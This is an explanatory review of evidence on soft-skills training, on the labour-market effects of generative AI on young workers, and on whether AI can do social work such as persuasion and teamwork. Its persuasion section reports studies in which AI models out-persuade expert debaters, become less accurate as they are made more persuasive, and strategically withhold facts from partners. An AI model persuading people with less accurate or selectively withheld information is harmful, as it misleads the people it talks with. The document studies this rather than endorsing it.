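The factories measured each woman's efficiency as the number of pieces she finished as a share of her target. Efficiency was about 54 per cent in the comparison group, and the training raised it by 7.4 percentage points, or 13.5 per cent. The increase lasted for at least the eight months that Adhvaryu and colleagues measured it. The range of plausible effects is wide, from less than half a percentage point to about 14 points.

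The pattern of the gains suggests that teamwork accounted for much of them. Trained women improved by about 4.4 points if they worked alone on an operation, 8.1 points with one co-worker and 11.8 with two. Untrained women on the same lines improved by 6.4 points, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Gratitude for the course would not explain why women gained more when they worked with others, and it should have been strongest during the course, when the gains were smaller.

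Training also helped most where supervisors did least to coordinate the line. The gains were 80 to 90 per cent smaller under supervisors who were one standard deviation more attentive than average. This fits Deming's idea that social skills make coordination easier, so the same course may be worth little where someone else already does the coordinating.

It is less clear which skills the women gained. In a survey at the end of the course, trained women scored higher on extroversion, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of traits tested. Extroversion accounted for about 30 per cent of the gain in output. The results for other personality traits were imprecise.

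### Who keeps the gain?

Trained women produced more, but their pay rose by only 0.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. This rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out one much above 1 per cent. *Hard and Soft Skills in Vocational Training* (Barrera-Osorio, Kugler and Silliman, 2020) cites an earlier version of the Indian study as showing higher wages, but the published version, *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training* (2023), also reports no effect on wages.

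Over the following year and a half, the women's promotion rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than the comparison group's rate of 13.4 per cent. But the median pay rise in the month of promotion was less than 2 per cent, because the firm kept salaries close to the legal minimum wage, which often did not rise from one grade to the next.

The programme cost the firm about $102,000, or $94 for each woman trained. About $56,000 of this was for trainers, materials and food, about $36,000 was lost production, and only about $10,000 was higher pay for trained women and their co-workers. Within 20 months of the programme's announcement, the firm had gained about $364,000 from higher output, a net return of 256 per cent.

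In a fully competitive labour market, other firms would have offered the women higher wages, because good communication is useful anywhere. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that other employers could not tell who had become better at working with others. This resembles the British finding that firms learn about less educated workers' social skills only gradually. A worker who pays for such a course may therefore gain much less from it than an employer would.

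The trial measured output on a sewing line, but a course for shop staff had a similar effect. Adhvaryu and colleagues cite a trial by María Prada, Graciana Rucci and Sergio Urzúa at a large Chilean retailer, where sales staff and managers received training in communication and leadership one day a week for five weeks. Sales rose by about 12 per cent for up to three months.

### Social or technical training for people looking for work?

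For people without a secure job, finding one matters more than how much they produce. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues compared social and technical training in Cali, Colombia, where a charity offered 160-hour courses for jobs such as cashier, security guard and kitchen assistant. The 663 applicants were 26 years old on average, and most were poor. A lottery gave 451 of them a place, and they were then randomly assigned to one of two versions of their course, with either 100 hours of social and 60 of technical teaching, or the reverse.

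Being offered a place raised the chance of formal employment by nearly 8 percentage points and monthly pay by about $21, counting people without formal work as earning nothing. About 60 per cent of those offered a place enrolled, so the effect on people who took the course was probably larger. The researchers estimate that the programme paid for itself in about eight months, which implies a cost of roughly $165 per person offered a place if they counted only the extra pay.

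The technical version worked better at first. Soon after the courses ended, being offered a place on the technical course raised formal employment by about 15 percentage points and monthly pay by $39. Being offered a place on the social course raised them by 11 points and $21, though the increase in pay was not statistically significant. The gap closed between six and twelve months after the courses, apparently because the technical group lost some of its gains while the social group kept theirs.

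This fits the idea that technical skills help people get a job and social skills help them keep it. But the records end 11 to 17 months after the courses, and the social group had only caught up by then. Both groups had at least 60 hours of each kind of teaching, so the comparison is between more and less social training.

The link to social skills themselves is weak. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues report that communication improved by 0.12 standard deviations among people in the social version, but they found no detectable difference in social skills between the two versions. Their questionnaire may have missed a difference because it distinguished poorly between people with above-average skills.

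Other trials of similar training found no benefit, or none that lasted. *The Impact of Soft Skills Training on Female Youth Employment* (Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) studied female graduates of public community colleges in Jordan. Women were chosen at random to receive soft-skills training, a voucher to help them find work, or both. According to Barrera-Osorio and colleagues, the training had no effect. This may be partly because it was much shorter than the Colombian course. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues also describe a trial in the Dominican Republic in which soft-skills training with an internship helped women for a short time and made men worse off.

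### Trials in richer countries

A recent French trial of a two-week soft-skills course for job seekers had better results. In *Soft Skills, Unemployment and Job Search*, Roth, Guadalupe and Roulet (2026) report that the course improved the skills that best predicted success in finding work. Participants got more full-time permanent contracts, reported higher earnings and were more likely to go on to further training.

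The researchers have not yet published the full study, and their summary does not give the size of these effects. According to the trial's registration, *Soft Skills for the Unemployed* (2023), call-centre staff phoned the job seekers in the treatment group and encouraged them to enrol. The trial can therefore measure the effect on people who take a course because of a phone call, and they may be more open to it than others.

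Schlosser and Shanan studied an Israeli programme that aimed to improve the motivation, confidence and interpersonal skills of people claiming income support. Employment rose by 8 percentage points, or 24 per cent, and the share receiving income support fell by 11 points. Participants also met weekly with an occupational trainer, so better social skills may explain only part of the improvement. In *Bridging Welfare and Work*, Fawaz, Hospido and Martí Llobet (2025) evaluated a similar programme in Spain that gave benefit recipients soft-skills training, personal coaching and help looking for work. Neither study isolates the effect of learning to work with others.

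### Is adulthood too late?

The best-known argument for teaching these skills early is the Heckman curve, named after the economist James Heckman, which shows the return to spending on skills falling with age. Young children learn many things more easily, and what they learn helps them learn more later. Adhvaryu and colleagues note that home visits and good preschools have improved children's soft skills. They also cite research suggesting that noncognitive skills are hard to change at later ages, particularly in people who start with low levels of them.

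Their own trial suggests the opposite on that last question. Before the lottery, factory staff had graded the women's leadership skills from 0 to 3. The training raised efficiency by about 14.5 points among women with the lowest grade and had no effect among those with the highest. The two findings may be compatible, because the course did not have to change anyone's character to work. For example, a woman can raise her line's output by learning to tell her supervisor about a faulty machine.

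Souto-Maior and Stevens point out that the best time to learn depends on the skill. In the standard model behind the Heckman curve, the return to late teaching relative to early teaching is simply

learning capacity at the later age / learning capacity at the earlier age

They add a second rate, the rate at which earlier learning loses relevance. A simplified example considers only how skilled someone is at 45. If the capacity to learn falls by 1 per cent a year, a course at 45 teaches about 82 per cent as much as the same course at 25. If the content loses 5 per cent of its relevance each year, only 36 per cent of what the person learned at 25 is still relevant at 45, so the later course adds more than twice as much to their skill at that age. If the loss of relevance is 1 per cent a year, which may be closer to the rate for social skills, the two courses add the same amount.

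The rates in this example are invented, and Souto-Maior and Stevens use simulations rather than data on real courses. They do cite evidence that the ability to learn social and emotional skills declines less with age than the ability to learn language. If so, early childhood is a good time to start because children have longer to use what they learn, but that is no reason to stop teaching adults.

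### Would displaced office workers benefit?

The trials show that a few weeks of training can change how adults perform at work, but office workers who have lost their jobs would probably not gain as much. The Indian women were about 27 on average and had been with the firm for less than a year and a half. Those already good at leading and communicating gained nothing. Someone with twenty years of office experience may be closer to that group, although long experience does not guarantee skill.

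Office work also differs from work on a sewing line in how much one person's communication affects everyone's output. On a sewing line, a single unresolved problem holds up the whole garment, and the factory counts the pieces every hour. Some office projects have similar bottlenecks, but many office workers do much of their work alone, and their output is harder to measure.

Pay could respond more in offices, because firms there are less likely to set it close to a legal minimum. But a displaced worker has to convince an employer who has not seen them at work, and the Colombian diplomas did not state which version of the course a person had taken. The French trial is the closest to this situation, since its participants were job seekers in a rich country, but its summary does not report results for office workers separately. Longer retraining programmes usually prepare people for a particular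 occupation, so whether they restore lost earnings is a separate question.

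## Which skills have gained and lost since generative AI arrived?

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the evidence on social and technical skills predates that release. Since then, employment of young Americans has fallen behind in occupations whose tasks AI can do, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations has roughly kept pace. Pay has changed much less. Young people's employment has fallen behind in customer service as well as in software, which does not fit the popular view that technical skills are losing value while social skills gain it. Economists still disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

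### Measuring AI exposure

Employment statistics rarely record who uses AI, so most researchers compare occupations by their AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a widely used measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, people and the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI could halve the time each O*NET task takes.

Such measures do not always agree. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between two older indices, one based on patents and the other on AI's scores on standard tests. Recent indices agree more closely. Schaal had AI models score the same tasks as Eloundou but on quite different questions, such as how much unwritten know-how each task requires, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.72.

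Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built a measure that rises as AI improves. They split 19,281 O*NET tasks into about 99,000 smaller steps and had three language models rate each step. The score for a task is

exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

A is the percentage of working time AI could save, and B is the percentage of the task it could complete to a professional standard without a person. C is the percentage of the task on which people keep an advantage. If A is 60, B is 30 and C is 40, the score is 50.

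Average exposure across occupations rose from about 12 before generative AI to 45 with AI agents, which carry out sequences of steps by themselves. It rose most for computer programmers and proofreaders, and least for kitchen workers and roofers. Across occupations, the increase correlates at 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work, so the measure reflects real use fairly well. But a high score does not show whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

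### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou's measure of exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent.

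Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass job losses. The gap among young workers came from weaker hiring. They became less likely to leave their jobs in both more and less exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed ones.

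Much else changed after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked some of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations at firms that had been in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth |
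|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Amount of remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the gap, although the sensitivity measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss effects on office work. Leaving out computer occupations also changes the gap little, so cutbacks in the technology sector cannot be the whole explanation. Controlling for education changes it more. With all three controls, the range of sampling error runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data no longer rule out a gap of zero.

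Choosing between the estimates is hard because graduates do most of the work exposed to AI. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. If young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is better.

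Earlier over-hiring explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of a pandemic boom would account for the first 13 points of that fall, but the boom's gains had already disappeared by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that. However, Morgan Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared.

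The gap may be this large only among ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19 per cent figure should therefore not be applied to the whole economy.

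Government records show a similar pattern by industry. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within each state and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that, after statistical adjustment, some of these trends may have begun before the release.

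Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using job advertisements to identify those that had adopted AI. They found that adopters cut early-career hiring by 22 per cent from 2023, as Schaal recounts. They call this seniority-biased technological change, because it favours senior over junior workers rather than graduates over non-graduates. The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm reorganising to save money might buy AI tools and stop recruiting beginners, even if neither decision caused the other.

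### Who lost ground in the national survey?

Dominski and colleagues used the nationally representative US Current Population Survey to compare occupations whose workers were similar in age, sex, race, education and region but whose AI exposure had grown by different amounts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each extra standard deviation of growth in exposure. One standard deviation is 12 points on their scale, roughly the difference between an average office occupation and an average computing one.

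The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT shows almost no decline. For three-year periods ending in 2025, the estimate is 3 to 5 per cent, so the larger figure depends on two recent quarters.

Most of the decline was among young people without a degree, whose numbers fell by about 10 per cent. The estimated fall among young graduates was about 3 per cent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations rose by over 4 per cent. But unemployment among graduates from these occupations also rose, by about half a percentage point.

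Remote work is the strongest rival explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and weaker junior hiring largely disappears when they account for remote work. In the national survey, the decline shrinks from 8.2 to 4.7 per cent when Dominski and colleagues hold constant both the amount of remote work and its change over the period, and the smaller estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. But AI might itself affect how much people work remotely, in which case this adjustment removes some of AI's effect.

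Other researchers find little effect overall. Dominski and colleagues place Massenkoff and McCrory's 2026 study in this group, and list Imas and Schaal among those who dispute that AI caused the losses among the young. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates up to the summer of 2026, but losses could still be concentrated among people without degrees. The survey also assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so people who were never hired into an exposed occupation are not counted among its unemployed.

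### Mixed evidence from Europe

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to government records. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, they found, with precise estimates, that adopting AI had no effect on earnings or hours. This is strong evidence against large early losses among people already in work, but an average over existing employees could miss a fall in the hiring of beginners.

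Norwegian registers do cover new entrants. Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono analysed records of all employers and employees from 2015 to March 2025 and found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. Their data end before the American gap most recently widened. Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen also found little effect in Finland.

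Results elsewhere in Europe differ. In Britain, firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a Swedish study that found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations. It also cites German research in which the decline was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for remote work and the recession.

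The OECD (2026) reports that young people's job prospects had begun to worsen before ChatGPT was released, and its evidence does not show that AI is responsible. AI therefore did not start the decline, but it could have contributed later.

### Pay has changed less than employment

In the ADP data, base pay followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both younger and older workers. Among people of all ages who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so some of the adjustment could be missing from these data.

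In the national survey, average hourly earnings grew about 2 per cent more for each standard deviation of growth in exposure. The average rose because exposed occupations had kept older and more educated workers, who earn more, not because anyone's skills had become more valuable. When Dominski and colleagues compared workers with the same characteristics, the increase disappeared.

David Autor and Neil Thompson offer one reason why pay might not change much. If technology takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people can do what remains, and their pay tends to rise. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job, and pay tends to fall. These effects could cancel out on average across exposed occupations. Employers may also recruit fewer people rather than cut wages.

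The effect on freelancers appeared sooner. On one online platform, the number of writing jobs fell by 2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hourly rates may not have fallen, because monthly earnings also depend on how much work people find. Demand for freelance translation also dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming grew by 24 per cent, even though AI can help with programming as well as writing.

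### Did social skills protect workers?

If social skills protected workers from AI, young people should have done better in social occupations than in less social ones that were equally exposed. Dominski and colleagues did not test this directly, but they calculated how much each occupation contributed to the decline among workers under 30. Office and administrative jobs accounted for 42 per cent of that decline, although they employ only 13 per cent of young workers. Customer service representatives alone accounted for about a quarter. Computing and mathematics, where exposure grew most, contributed only 2 per cent.

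Sales, management and legal occupations did better than the method predicted. Their exposure grew more than average, but employment among young workers held up. These jobs involve a lot of persuasion and negotiation, which offers some support for the idea that social skills helped. But customer service representatives, who also deal with people all day, fared worst.

The difference may depend on the purpose of the conversation. Dominski and colleagues describe much of the lost work as routine handling of information, such as answering a standard question about an account. The long decline of secretarial jobs had already shown that work involving constant contact with people can be easy to automate. Sales, management and law also require judgement, and a court will not accept a chatbot in place of a licensed lawyer. The comparison cannot separate the effects of judgement and licensing from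 those of social skill.

Finding "equally exposed" occupations is also a problem. In the formula above, C includes work that needs interpersonal trust, so jobs that depend on trust get lower exposure scores. If a social and a less social occupation have the same score, they must therefore differ in some other way that offsets the effect of trust. A fairer test would use an exposure measure that ignores social content and add Deming's O*NET score for social skill separately.

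Occupations whose exposure to AI grew less than average account for about two-fifths of the estimated decline, because their young workforces held up or grew while those in more exposed jobs shrank. Nursing, one of these occupations, is highly social, but nurses also have to be physically present, so their success is weak evidence of the value of social skills alone.

How people use AI in a job may matter more than how social the job is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Anthropic's AI model Claude to see whether people in each occupation mostly had it do tasks for them or help with their own work. Each additional standard deviation of the first kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25. The second kind had no clear link with employment at that age, but each additional standard deviation was associated with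 about 2 per cent higher employment among people aged 41 to 49.

### What advertisements ask for

Rost and Stephany cite research on 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, who found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI have declined relative to those for other occupations since ChatGPT's release. The drop was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones, which is hard to reconcile with the American payroll data. Vacancies may be a poor guide to hiring, though, because AI makes advertisements so easy to write that employers post more jobs they do not seriously intend to fill.

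The closest evidence that employers want more social skills where AI is spreading comes from software jobs. Westby and colleagues found that junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones, and that employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior jobs they still advertised. Employers may be giving beginners work that once went to senior staff.

A change in which jobs firms advertise could produce the same result. Suppose 50 of 100 junior advertisements mention communication, and firms then stop advertising 20 simple jobs that never required it. The share mentioning communication rises to 62.5 per cent, even though no employer has changed its requirements. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare advertisements for the same job at the same firm, as Deming and Noray did for earlier years.

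Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* that job advertisements mention AI and "soft" skills more often than before, and routine tasks such as data entry less often. Their 157,552 advertisements come from a dozen unrelated public collections and one online feed. One collection covers American jobs from 2019, and several others contain only AI or data jobs. The trends could therefore reflect which collections cover each year. Their soft-skills category also mixes communication with analytical and ethical skills.

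Mäkelä and colleagues found that jobs that make intensive use of AI increasingly reward analytical thinking and resilience, neither of which is a social skill in Deming's sense. The advertisements as a whole suggest that employers want people who can handle less structured work, but it is unclear whether employers now place more value on working with others.

### The premium for AI skills

Job advertisements that require AI skills offer about 20 per cent higher pay than comparable ones (Bone and colleagues, 2025, cited in Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*). This is not a reliable estimate of how much learning to use AI would raise a worker's pay, because firms that ask for AI skills may pay more for other reasons, and people with these skills may differ from others in motivation or education.

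Stephany and colleagues ran an experiment to avoid this problem. In August and September 2025, 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, looked at pairs of invented CVs and chose whom to interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. The researchers varied whether a CV listed AI skills, so they could measure how those skills affected a candidate's chance of being chosen.

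AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. For most applicants, a certificate added little to claiming the skill, but a university certificate in AI raised the chances of office assistants without a degree by up to 25 points. The effect was weakest for graphic designers, whose recruiters were more worried about what AI was doing to creative work. Recruiters who often used AI themselves gave applicants more credit for AI skills.

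The experiment shows that recruiters respond to AI skills when choosing whom to interview, but it did not measure job offers or pay. Recruiters had to choose between two candidates, so the experiment measured an advantage over a rival, which nobody would gain if every applicant listed the same skills.

Even so, knowing how to use AI tools is a technical skill, and employers seem willing to reward it. This fits the earlier pattern of technical change, in which some tools lose value and others gain it.

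### Why the young are not gaining

Deming and Noray's obsolescence model predicts that fast change in skills favours young workers, because they have the latest training while older workers' skills go out of date. Young technical workers did earn an unusually large premium in the 1980s. Skills have been changing again since 2022, but young people in occupations exposed to AI are struggling to get hired.

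One explanation is that AI replaces what people learn in courses before it replaces what they learn from experience. Language models train on text such as textbooks and manuals, which set out codified knowledge like accounting rules or programming syntax. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which client will object to a plan, comes from practice and is harder to write down.

A small change to the model shows why this would hurt beginners most. In Deming and Noray's version, knowledge from college and knowledge from work lose value at the same rate. Suppose instead that AI removes 30 per cent of the value of college knowledge and leaves experience untouched. A worker starts with 10 units of skill from college and gains one unit from work each year, with no other losses. AI then reduces the value of that worker's skill by 30 per cent in the first year of a career, when all of it comes from college.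 The reduction is 15 per cent in the eleventh year and 10 per cent in the twenty-first, because experience makes up more of the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. When they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the second result remained significant but the first did not.

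The national survey fits the explanation less well, because most of the decline there is among young people without degrees, who have spent less time in courses. The ADP data also show losses among workers up to age 30 in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, so experience seems to protect these workers less.

Beginners may instead be losing out because they get the simplest tasks. Rost and Stephany tested this in a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine needing extra capacity for entry-level work, and randomly assigned them to read about either standardised tasks or tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the more complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

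Both groups of managers considered an entry-level job, so the difference must come from the tasks, not the worker's age. The managers were answering about an imagined decision, but their answers fit the losses in customer service and clerical work better than an explanation based on college knowledge alone. AI may also help beginners work faster, so that a firm needs fewer of them for the same output. That should reduce hiring for complex tasks as well as simple ones.

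Young people could also be losing ground if the value of their skills has not changed. Firms have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, which protects people who already have jobs and hurts those looking for their first. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and the hiring slowdown would affect them at that age. This cannot easily explain the whole gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree.

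The obsolescence model may still describe part of what is happening. For a time after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, as the model predicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that firms may have stopped recruiting the lowest-paid beginners, which would increase average pay even if nobody's pay rose. The pay difference has since narrowed.

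Recent training may also give young people less of an advantage than it did in the 1980s, if experienced workers can learn the new tools in a short course. In the hiring experiment, listing AI skills partly or fully offset the disadvantage that candidates of about 60 faced against candidates of about 32.

The German managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise.

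## Can AI do the social part of work?

In 2017, Deming attributed the growing value of social skills partly to computers being "still very poor at simulating human interaction". In written conversation, language models now persuade people better than human experts do, and persuasion is one of the four skills in Deming's measure of how social an occupation is. The evidence on negotiation and on understanding other people is more mixed, and very little of it comes from speech or face-to-face contact. What computers can do today does not affect Deming's estimates of past wages, but it does affect any forecast based on them.

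### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

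| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 points |

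All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that none of the 275 human persuaders in these two studies matched the AI's average.

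The AI won by supplying more information faster. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only drew with them. But even a draw with champion debaters shows that the AI is no longer poor at this kind of human interaction.

In speech, the listener limits how much anyone can say, so AI's advantage in persuasion might largely disappear. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a small voice test, in which AI changed the opinions of 24 people more than control conversations did. However, participants could also read a transcript, and the test did not compare AI with a human persuader.

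AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer surveys. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Having to type may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An employer might therefore still hesitate to replace a salesperson with the most persuasive model. These methods also increased persuasion more than tailoring the message to the individual did. Because persuasion depended little on knowing who the person was, it is weaker evidence of social skill in the wider sense.

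### Finding out what someone wants

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows, believes or wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that requires it. A persuader has to get a partner to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, but the partner is missing four. The partner will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to decide which facts to reveal and which to hold back, based on what the partner already knows and values.

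In one version, the partner was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to discover them by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. But when the partners were human, o3 was more persuasive than people were, most clearly when it could see the partners' knowledge and preferences.

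o3 could thus win people over with good rhetoric, without first discovering what they wanted. That may be enough for a sales pitch, but a negotiator who has to reconcile two sides needs to know what each would accept. This experiment is the closest of these to a negotiation, and it suggests that skill at persuasion does not guarantee skill at bargaining. However, o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may be much better at asking the right questions.

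### Customer service

The best-known result on customer service comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who found that AI assistance raised the productivity of customer support workers by 15 per cent on average, with larger gains for the less skilled (cited in Ju and Aral, 2025, *Collaborating with AI Agents*). A firm could therefore handle the same number of enquiries with fewer staff.

Deming wrote that social skill would matter in customer service to the extent that the outcome is uncertain and the worker has to tailor it to the client. A consultant's advice fits this description but routine enquiries do not, which is consistent with young people's recent job losses in customer service.

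### Working with a colleague or with AI

AI can also take the place of a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 791 staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing products for real problems in their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

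Pairs without AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than people working alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Adding a colleague therefore raised the score by only 0.02 when people had AI. The standard errors are a little over 0.1, so a colleague may still have made a modest difference even with AI. Individuals with AI also wrote proposals more than twice as long as individuals without it did, which may have impressed the judges.

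Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI, which seems to have supplied what a colleague from the other specialism would have known. AI also helped staff who rarely developed new products. Working with AI and no colleague, they did about as well as teams that included someone experienced.

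People kept an advantage in choosing between ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop into a proposal. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with 37 per cent for those using AI. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The AI users still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

To study how people communicate with an AI partner, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent, making online advertisements for a think tank's report. Both kinds of partner could chat, write text and choose pictures. People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker, though two people made about a third more in total than one person with AI. The AI teams wrote better text but chose worse pictures, and advertisements from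 both kinds of team performed about equally well when Ju and Aral ran them on the social network X.

Friendly conversation went with higher output only in human teams. When the share of social and emotional messages was ten percentage points higher, human teams produced about 0.4 more advertisements per worker, while people with an AI partner produced about 0.06 fewer, which is practically no difference. People chose how friendly to be, so productive teams may simply have had more time to chat. Still, the result fits Weidmann and Deming's earlier finding that good team players seem to raise their colleagues' effort, since AI does not need encouragement.

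Both experiments were short, and people who share an office for years have more to coordinate than people who meet for a day. Ju and Aral also ran their experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o, so the results probably understate what a current AI agent could contribute.

### Would people rather deal with a person?

Most of these experiments measured how well AI performs, and participants could not choose whom to deal with. Customers who dislike talking to a machine can go to a competitor that employs people, which would give firms a reason to keep hiring people even if AI did the job equally well.

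Employees do not seem to mind AI as a colleague. At Procter & Gamble, people who worked alone with AI reported a rise in enthusiasm and energy that was 0.46 standard deviations larger than that of people who worked alone without it. Compared with the same group, the rise was 0.27 larger for pairs without AI and 0.64 larger for pairs with AI. This suggests that AI can supply some of the emotional benefit of company, although Dell’Acqua and colleagues measured these changes during a day that also served as a training programme, when the tool may have felt new and exciting. People's moods also do not show whether AI understood how they felt.

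Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but about 95 per cent of those working with AI guessed correctly. Those who guessed correctly were willing to work with AI but treated it differently from a person, giving it more instructions and making less small talk.

Patients and clients may feel differently from employees, especially when the stakes are high, but these experiments did not test that. If people will pay extra for human contact, the workers who provide it well should gain. But a legal requirement to use a human worker need not raise the return to social skill. For example, a rule that only a licensed lawyer may appear in court protects the jobs of lawyers with poor social skills as much as those of lawyers with good ones.

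### Who works well with AI?

If working with AI takes some of the same skills as working with people, social skills could keep their value even when AI replaces colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some alone, then others with help from GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

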